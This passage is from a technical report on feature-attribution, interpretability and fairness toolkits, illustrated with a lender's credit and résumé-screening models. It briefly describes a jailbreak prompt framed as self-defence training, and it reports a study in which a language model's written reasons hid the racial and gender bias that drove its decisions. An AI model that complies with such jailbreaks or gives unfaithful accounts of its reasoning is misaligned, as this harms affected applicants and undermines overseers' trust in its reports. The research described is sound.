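More computing power reduces sampling noise, but it does not help with the problem that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies. The paper's main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the background average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

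Suppose the lender's model uses only income. The applicant earns 30,000 and scores 0.55, and the background average is 0.75. Completeness then fixes the attribution to income at −0.20, but many models fit that description. Here are two:

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 35,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Background average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Attribution to income | −0.20 | −0.20 |

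A small pay rise helps her under Model 1 and hurts her under Model 2. The averages can still match, because the models can also differ for people whose incomes are far from hers.

The theorem generalizes this. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to tell a model that rises near the applicant from one that falls. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognizing a falling model and specificity the probability of recognizing a rising one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

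sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 1, so the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "sensitive to postcode" and "insensitive to postcode". The proof requires some background cases outside the neighbourhood in question and a type of model flexible enough to behave independently there, which includes neural networks but not weighted sums.

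The theorem concerns the worst possible model, and explanations may be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably. The theory that led many of Krishna's participants to prefer SHAP is therefore a poor guide for users who want to know the effect of a small change.

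The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to run the model on altered inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of the applicant's value, the user tries n random values in that range and looks for a change in output of more than ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, this never raises a false alarm, and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

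With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Varying ten features together takes about 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for most lenders. The formula doesn't cover boosted trees, because their scores jump, but the lender can find the jumps by inspecting the trees.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

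### When the feature that matters gets zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and as irrelevant otherwise.

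Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, have an example with only two features. Rescaled to the lender's scores from 0 to 100, with four equally common types of applicant, it looks like this:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30 | 70 |
| High income | 60 | 60 |

An applicant with a high income and a long history scores 60. Her high income guarantees that score, and her history makes no difference to it. The average over all four types is 55, and over the two with long histories it is 65. Her Shapley values are therefore:

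| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 5 | 0 |
| History, then income | −5 | 10 |
| Average | 0 | 5 |

Income gets nothing and history gets all 5 points. This can happen in larger models too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. Létoffé and colleagues describe models with smooth output that have the same problem.

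A defender of SHAP can answer that the arithmetic is right and the critics are measuring something else. Learning that this applicant has a high income raises the expected score by 5 in one order and lowers it by 5 in the other, so the correct average is 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that earlier advocates of Shapley values made strong claims about what the values mean, and that a feature "of paramount importance" can get a 0. This is a good argument against reading a 0 as "no influence", as most people would in a letter, but it does not refute SHAP as a way of dividing a score's distance from the average score among the features.

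The exact 0 also depends on the background data. If 80% of applicants had long histories, whatever their income, income would get −3 and history +2. Income would then rank first by size, but history would still get points even though it cannot change the score.

The explanation also depends on whether the lender is explaining the score or the decision. If the lender approves everyone with at least 50 points, either a high income or a long history guarantees approval. Both features are then relevant, and their Shapley values for the decision are equal.

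Some defenders of SHAP argue from its results. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but points to its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want the main conclusions of such work reassessed. The citations are weak evidence. A discovery confirmed by later experiments would be better evidence that SHAP had guided researchers usefully, though it would not guarantee that SHAP would do so in the next case.

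The critics want to keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to v, the function that gives the value of each set of known features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed replacements for v. Létoffé and colleagues use a version in which v is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, income then gets a score of 1 and history gets 0.

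Their package nuSHAP computes these corrected scores. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets. The average similarity, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.84 on a simple dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on the Adult income data and 0 on handwritten digits. These figures show how often the choice of v matters, but not which ranking is more useful. The new v has a weakness too, because one rare exception is enough to invalidate a guarantee. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee against only a sample of cases.

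### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a lender that expects a complaint would prefer one that nobody can contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the lender can usually get such an explanation without falsifying anything, because it makes so many of the choices behind the explanation itself.

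A lender explaining a decision can choose the method, choose its settings, or pick from the results. For one person in the Adult income data, four methods gave markedly different charts for the same boosted-tree model. In the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant, and nothing obliges a lender to send one that mentions a feature it would rather not discuss.

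The lender also chooses the model, which can change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression.

Finally, it chooses the background data, and this choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. In an example constructed by Bordt and colleagues, switching the background from one population group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

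A judge could not easily call any of these choices wrong, since each is defensible and there is no agreed true explanation to compare them with. Some lenders might go further and deliberately hide discrimination. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations conceal the discrimination. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner could in principle detect some of these deliberate attacks by reviewing the code, but they see much less hope of challenging an ordinary choice of model or settings that happens to produce a convenient explanation.

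They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing selection rates on data the examiner chooses. Even checking that the explanations relate to the model at all requires querying it, and an examiner who can do that doesn't need the explanations.

This is convincing for a regulator with staff and computers, but a refused applicant has neither and may see only the letter. A regulator could help her by prescribing the method, settings and background data before anyone applies. This would remove much of the lender's discretion, though the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues expect glassbox models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that tested this in an adversarial setting. The lender that stored pay twice changed the main reason in an EBM's exact explanation,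 so some manipulation would still be possible.

### Scoring explanations without a known answer

The lender can check a prediction against what the borrower later did, but it has no record of the true explanation, so benchmarks have to measure something else. ExplainBench, by Afful, runs LIME, SHAP and DiCE on COMPAS, Adult income and LendingClub data and scores them on fidelity (another word for faithfulness), sparsity (how few features an explanation uses) and stability (how little it changes when the input changes slightly). Afful says there is no standard framework for such comparisons, although OpenXAI, a large benchmark that includes stability metrics, dates from 2022. Quantus, another Python package, collects similar metrics for explanations of neural networks.

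An explanation method can easily score well on stability and sparsity without describing the model correctly. One that gave income as the reason for every applicant's result would be perfectly stable and very sparse. A high fidelity score is harder to get this way, but fidelity is defined in different ways. One test removes the features an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The result describes the retrained model rather than the one that refused the applicant.

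For the applicant with a high income and a long history, whether SHAP or the corrected scores do better depends on the test. One reasonable test is whether the attributions add up to the 5 points between her score and the average. SHAP passes, with 0 for income and 5 for history, and the corrected scores of 1 and 0 fail. Another is whether changing the top-ranked feature changes her score. SHAP fails because it ranks history first, and her score stays at 60 with a short history. The corrected scores pass because they rank income first, and a low income moves her score to 70.

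Benchmarks are more useful for ruling methods out. If an explainer gives the same output for a trained model and for one that has learned nothing, its output cannot describe what the trained model learned. People are unlikely to spot this by eye. Bordt and colleagues found that, on a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP charts of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

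## Toolkits for neural networks and language models

Suppose the lender starts asking applicants for a letter about their circumstances. A language model, a neural network that generates text, receives the letter with three months of bank statements and writes a recommendation. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. One applicant's documents total 3,000 tokens, and the recommendation is 200 tokens long.

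LIME and SHAP can run on this model, but they work much less well than on a three-column table. Fitting a regression with a separate weight for each of 3,000 tokens requires at least 3,000 runs of the model, and each run takes far more computation than a run of boosted trees. The model also generates many tokens instead of a single score to explain. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SHAP package treats each generated token as a separate prediction. Here, that would mean 600,000 attributions, many of them for fragments of words.

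Hiding a feature is also harder in text. An explainer can fill in a missing income from the background data, but the fourth word of a letter has no typical value. Suppose the applicant writes "I have never missed a payment". If the explainer deletes "never", the sentence means the opposite, so the attribution compares her letter with one that admits a missed payment instead of one that doesn't mention the subject. The explainer could insert a placeholder, but placeholders may have been rare in the model's training data. It could also use a second language model to write a replacement, but then the explanation would depend on that model too.

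### Integrated gradients and Captum

Gradient methods avoid most of the repeated runs because one backward pass through a neural network gives the slope of the score for every feature at once. But if the score has levelled off, the slope can be close to 0 even for a feature that raised the score a lot.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

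IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the two-feature applicant whose score rose from 50 to 100, the formula F = 50 + 10a + 20b + 20ab gives the same four scores as before, where a is income and b is credit history, each going from 0 to 1. At the applicant's own values, the slopes are 30 for income and 40 for history, which add up to 70, but the score rose by only 50. Their averages along the line are 20 and 30, which add up to 50.

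These are also the Shapley values, but the two methods can give different results. If the last term were 20a²b, integrated gradients would attribute 13.3 of its 20 points to income and 6.7 to history, while the Shapley values would still split them equally. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to it.

For text, the line runs between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A point halfway between "never" and a blank token doesn't correspond to any word, so the method tests the model on unrealistic inputs, as SHAP does with its imaginary applicants. The user also has to choose the baseline, just as a SHAP user chooses background data.

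Captum offers integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and other methods. Its developers extended it to language models in 2023. For these models, it explains the log probability of the whole response, which gives one number per input token instead of a table of 600,000 numbers, but the user needs access to the model's probabilities. Wei and colleagues say that Captum's standard LIME is less effective than their own modified version for the same number of model runs. That comparison comes from a paper by several of the same researchers.

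Gradient explanations can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps for image networks by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and computing the maps again. Some methods passed these "sanity checks", but guided backpropagation still produced maps that neatly outlined the object, even after all the trained weights had been replaced.

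The problem extends beyond heat maps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The lender can check for this problem by applying its explanation method to a copy of its model with random weights.

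### Interpreto

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a Python library for explaining models in the format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It supports both classifiers and text generators, and offers attribution methods and concept-based explanations.

Interpreto's attribution methods score how much each word in a text influenced the model's output. They can also score tokens or sentences. The user supplies the model, the text and, if the model generates text, the response to explain. Four of the methods alter the input and six use gradients. In one example, a classifier labels "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, mainly because of "thrilled". For generated text, the user clicks on an output token to see which inputs mattered most to it. One explanation usually requires 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which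 take seconds.

Concept explanations start from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The library splits the model at a chosen layer, runs a collection of texts through the first part and records the activations. It then looks for recurring patterns in them. One of its 15 options, Semi-NMF, approximates the table of activations A as

A ≈ C × D, with no negative entries in C

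Each row of D is a pattern, or concept, and C contains the amount of each concept in each token. A language model then names each concept based on the texts where it is strongest. The library can also use gradients to estimate how much each concept matters to the output.

The online gallery covers three small classifiers and three generators (GPT-2, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B). Finding and naming 20 concepts in Qwen3-0.6B from 100 news articles took under three minutes on an RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card. Large sparse autoencoders, another option, can take hours.

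The concept names are the weak point because many are too similar. The first ten for Qwen3-0.6B include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References", which a reader could hardly tell apart. A lender looking for a concept like "lives in the east" could miss it if the library had named it "Entity References". Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the names depend heavily on the instructions to the naming model. When a concept makes no sense, nobody can yet determine whether the fault lies in the model, the patterns or the name.

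### ICX360

IBM's ICX360 explains a response in terms of the prompt, including any documents in it. It has three explainers, which need different levels of access to the model:

| Explainer | Result | Access |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | A score for each paragraph, sentence, phrase or word | Text alone, or token probabilities |
| CELL | A slightly changed prompt that leads to a different response | Text alone |
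| Token Highlighter | A score for each token, which the user can average over longer passages | Gradients |

MExGen extends LIME and SHAP, and needs fewer model runs because it starts with large units of text. If an applicant's documents have 150 sentences of 20 tokens each, it could score the sentences first, then split only the top three into tokens. That makes 210 units to score instead of 3,000. To measure the effect of each change to the prompt, MExGen calculates how probable the original response remains. If the model returns only text, it measures how similar the new response is to the original.

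CELL produces counterfactuals for prompts. In the paper's example, a model answers "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changes "way" to "price", and the answer becomes "$1,099". The search used 10 of the 50 model calls allowed. The example shows that a contrast can explain little, because the edited prompt asks a different question.

Token Highlighter computes the slope of the response's log probability with respect to each token's embedding, and uses the length of that slope as the score:

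score of token i = ‖ ∂ log p(response | prompt) / ∂eᵢ ‖

The user can also choose a response that the model never gave. Wei and colleagues use the response "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" to examine a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In a prompt that poses as a lesson in self-defence, the request to teach recruits "how to cause physical harm" scores 0.190, compared with 0.152 and 0.136 for the sentences that set the scene. The scores are lengths, which have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the likelihood of the response.

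The paper doesn't name the language models in its examples, and its only cost figure is the ten calls, so the lender would have to measure the cost on its own documents. The package includes a faithfulness test that alters the passages in order of their scores and records how much the response changes.

### Libraries that open a model's internals

TransformerLens and NNsight are libraries for researchers who want to know what happens inside a model between prompt and response. They let a user record a model's activations and change them during a run. For example, if a lender's developer suspects that part of the model represents an applicant's neighbourhood, they can change the activations there and see whether the recommendation changes.

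SAELens trains sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector a as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. It minimizes

‖ a − Σ fₖdₖ ‖² + λ Σ |fₖ|

where dₖ is the direction of feature k and fₖ is its strength. The first term keeps the sum close to the original activations, and the second keeps most strengths at 0. Delphi then helps to describe the features in words, and SAEBench compares autoencoders. Anthropic (2025) describes the next step, circuit tracing, which identifies such features and then works out how they interact to produce an output. An open-source circuit tracer lets outsiders do this for some open models.

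All these libraries need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which send customers only text and sometimes probabilities. If the lender rents a closed model, it can use only methods like CELL and MExGen, and it must rely on the developer for any information about the model's internals.

### Readable neurons

Single neurons seemed unreadable because the same neuron could respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this step may often be unnecessary.

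*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Facts usually involve many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts.

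Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, but calls this a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts (specialized parts) of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

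*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many for anyone to read to explain one token, even if each neuron is clear.

Tools like SAELens use an extra network, an autoencoder, which takes time to train and only approximates the model, so users have to check its faithfulness. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. It seems sensible to try neurons before training an autoencoder, and Interpreto already accepts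 them as concepts.

### Testing for bias with paired prompts

A developer can test a language model for bias without examining its internals. In a paired-prompt test, the model receives two versions of a text that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. Group metrics, by contrast, compare real applicants, whose finances differ. The paired-prompt test also doesn't require records of who repaid their loans.

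Suppose the lender runs 1,000 letters through its model, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B:

| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 600 | 50 |
| A version refused | 30 | 320 |

The approval rates are 65% and 63%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, uses only the 80 letters whose result changed and gives (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0. This is above 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The name coincided with a different decision for 8% of letters, which the two-point gap in approval rates does not show. Some of those differences may come from randomness in the model, which the lender can measure by submitting identical letters twice.

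LangFair, an open-source package from the American health company CVS Health, automates bias testing of language models. It takes the user's own prompts, swaps words that indicate race or gender, and measures how the responses differ, for example in tone. It also scores responses for toxicity and stereotypes. Testing with the user's own prompts can reveal problems that a simpler, less realistic test would miss.

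In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models for bias in hiring. They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate, and asked eight models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompts gave little other context, the differences in interview rates between groups nearly disappeared, as earlier studies had found.

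Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gaps consistently favoured black and female candidates, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the company text. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures are dated, but there is little reason to trust a newer model that has passed only the simple test.

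Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias either. When anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly black students, models favoured them over résumés that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The college worked as a proxy for race, though it may also signal other things, such as prestige.

For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks also edited the activations. They found the direction u that separates the average activations for two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups along it. During each run, they moved every activation vector v to that midpoint:

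v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points, and typically under 1. The costs varied. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
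| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the average by only 6 points, and the average rose by 13.5. An employer or lender that used the edit would have to recheck the quality of its decisions as well as the gap between the groups.

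### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

A language model can also write out its reasons, which takes much less work than any of these tests. Karvonen and Marks checked whether such reasons revealed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

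One of these résumés listed about 20 years of information technology work, mostly in the military and government. When the name was "Tamika Williams", the model's response described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was "Todd Baker", the response cited the same background as a reason to doubt that he was among the top candidates. Either response would look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would need to compare them to see the problem.

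Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé or a loan letter does not require such steps. This advantage may be shrinking even on hard problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitoring activations directly.

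If the lender copied its model's stated reasons into adverse action notices, it could therefore send equally convincing letters to two applicants with the same finances. It should at least change the fact cited as the reason in the applicant's documents and check whether the recommendation changes. If the model gives a short employment history as the reason but still recommends refusal when the history is ten years longer, the lender needs to find another reason before it writes to the applicant.

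## How practitioners use the toolkits, and who maintains them

An employee of the lender can run a faithful method with sensible settings and still misread the chart. Since about 2020, researchers have been studying how data scientists use these packages, and most of their findings are discouraging.

### Planted flaws in an income dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what usually goes wrong in their work. The researchers built six of these problems into an exercise with the Adult income data, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and answered questions, six using InterpretML's additive models and five using SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model.

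| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal workers under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Divided weekly hours into four rough bands | 3 of 11 |
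| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants had to spot the first four problems themselves, and they did so in only 11 of 44 chances. For the last two problems, the question almost reveals the answer. Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

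The false ages produced a spike at 38. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided the spike made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the same corrupted records, got the same pattern as SHAP, and took the match as confirmation. Several participants trusted the packages because they were public and widely used.

A survey of 197 practitioners followed. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many voiced a suspicion or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Some participants invented reasons for what they saw. One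 thought it was correct that the model gave widowed people a higher chance of a high income, because they are more likely to inherit assets.

Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis in a chart of a single prediction, and about half did not understand it at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

In one study, InterpretML users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, and with less effort. Three of the study's six authors also created InterpretML, so an independent replication would be useful. But the team registered its comparisons in advance, and the questions about reading the charts had fixed correct answers.

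### Ready-made charts compared with writing the code

The 2020 study had no group without explanations, so it could not test whether the charts were better than no explanation. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same income data, again with the false ages and the duplicated education column. The control group had a boosted-tree model and had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted. The other groups had InterpretML's charts, SHAP's charts, or one of two interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google.

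| Group | Minutes | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| InterpretML | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

These scores are worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, and random guessing would have scored 40% on average. The people with tools often chose a wrong answer that looked like the obvious one on the chart, rather than guessing at random.

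Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency to stop at an answer that seems good enough. They had hoped interactive features would make people think harder. The dashboards took more effort than the static charts but didn't improve the answers. One participant complained about the number of colours, words and toggles.

The experiment does not show that explanations themselves are harmful, because the control group could get them too, through hints that included code for feature importance and a link to a package that explains single predictions. The groups differed in whether the charts were there from the start or participants had to work for them. Each group also had only 22 to 25 people, and times in the control group varied greatly. Everyone who finished received the same $25 gift card, so participants had less reason to be careful than an employee who has to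 sign a refusal letter.

### Fairness toolkits, 2021 to 2023

Research on fairness toolkits has relied more on interviews. Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits with what practitioners in industry wanted. They found that the toolkits had compatibility problems, integrated poorly with other tools and were inadequately documented, and that practitioners wanted support for more complex algorithms. Developers have since released new versions, so some of these complaints may be out of date. Compatibility is still a problem, and the lender would run into it if it tried to install AI Fairness 360 alongside the current version of XGBoost.

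In 2022, Deng and others asked industry practitioners to think aloud as they worked with fairness toolkits, then checked the findings with an anonymous survey. According to *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), the participants recognized the limits of their own knowledge and wanted help from experts in the field where the model would be used. This and similar studies also found that practitioners often redefined their task inappropriately to fit the toolkit. Suppose the lender's model sets credit limits between 500 and 20,000. A developer who turned the limits into "approve" or "refuse" to calculate a selection rate could miss that group B receives much lower limits.

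Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would develop a model. Those new to fairness toolkits worked on one task before a toolkit tutorial and another after it. The toolkits made people more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, but didn't make them think more about other harms or whether to build the model at all. Some participants treated the metrics as a checklist without considering their limits. A lender that did this could pass every group metric with loans that ruined borrowers in both groups equally often.

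The participants were unpaid volunteers, and most had joined to learn about such harms or to help science. Box-ticking may therefore be more common among practitioners who care less about the subject.

A better toolkit would solve only part of this, because training and company incentives also affected what people did. The 2022 paper *Seeing Like a Toolkit* makes the related criticism that AI ethics toolkits in general lack guidance on power within organizations. For example, if an analyst at the lender finds a gap in approval rates, no metric will help them deal with a manager who doesn't want to hear about it.

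### What projects on GitHub do with the toolkits

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) examined code rather than interviews, in which people may describe their work as more careful than it is. In March 2025, the researchers searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for projects that import any of seven fairness toolkits. They found 1,096 candidates, but about half were course materials or code for reproducing research papers. Only 31 seemed to apply machine learning to a practical problem, and 20 were left after the researchers removed copies and projects that mentioned a toolkit without using it. These 20 projects had 5,777 commits, or recorded changes.

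The latest versions contained 106 calls to fairness functions. Of these, 99 measured or plotted bias and seven reduced it. Fairlearn's metrics module accounted for 50. Developers usually added metrics early and then left them unchanged, and the median call stayed in the code for about 620 days. Only four projects added mitigation, one to two years after the metrics, and it stayed in the code for a median of 140 days.

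Cannavale and colleagues call this pattern "set-and-forget". Developers may avoid mitigation, they suggest, because it changes the data, the training or the decisions, and can make the model less accurate. Calculating metrics carries no such risk, but a developer who never recalculates them won't notice when the applicants change. The lender's gap in true positive rates could grow from 0.10 to 0.20 within a year, and a developer who measured it only at launch would still have a figure of 0.10.

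The sample is less representative of working developers than the filtering suggests. Two of the 20 projects have the same course code in their names, and eight others began and ended between September and December 2024, so some of those may also be student work. The figure of 620 days is misleading because, according to the dates in the paper, only KServe, a platform for running models, had that much time between its first and last commits. Many of the other calls have probably survived because nobody has worked on the code since. The search also covered only public code, which would leave out most banks' lending models. The study is good evidence that public projects rarely use mitigation, but weak evidence about what lenders do.

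### Which fairness tools still have maintainers

The tools themselves are often neglected too. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, analysed 61 fairness tools on GitHub, although the number in their abstract is 50. They classified 32.2% as active and 62.7% as inactive. The owners of the other 5.1% had archived them, making the code read-only. According to the abstract, 53% of projects became inactive within their first three years.

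Projects from companies and other non-academic organizations were generally the most active. Most of the active projects resolved reported problems in under 50 days on average, but the Responsible AI Toolbox and Aequitas took more than 200. A lender that finds a bug in either of those two will probably have to fix it itself.

Release history is a better guide than popularity to whether a toolkit is maintained. AI Fairness 360 had 838 forks, which are copies developers make to build on or change the code, and Fairlearn had 418. But the latest listed release of AI Fairness 360 is from April 2024, while Fairlearn's is from June 2026.

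In a separate comparison of 62 tools, Mim and colleagues found that 30 only detect bias and 32 can also reduce it. Fifty-two of the tools support classification, but only 10 support language models. All the active tools were for Python or R.

### Choosing a package

How much an abandoned package matters depends on what the lender uses it for. A selection rate is one number divided by another, so a developer could replace an abandoned metrics package in an afternoon. An Explainable Boosting Machine or a mitigation algorithm is much harder to replace because the lender's decisions depend on it. For these tools, it makes sense to read the licence and insist on recent releases and more than one active maintainer.

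Updates also carry risks, because new versions of InterpretML and SHAP have sometimes produced different explanations from the same data. If the lender records the package versions behind each explanation, it can reproduce past letters with the old installation and use a newer one for new applicants.

A small set of tests with known answers would catch many errors after an update. The 1,000 applicants for the riskier loan should give selection rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and the two-feature example should give Shapley values of 20 for income and 30 for credit history. If either result changes, a developer needs to find out why before anyone uses the new version.

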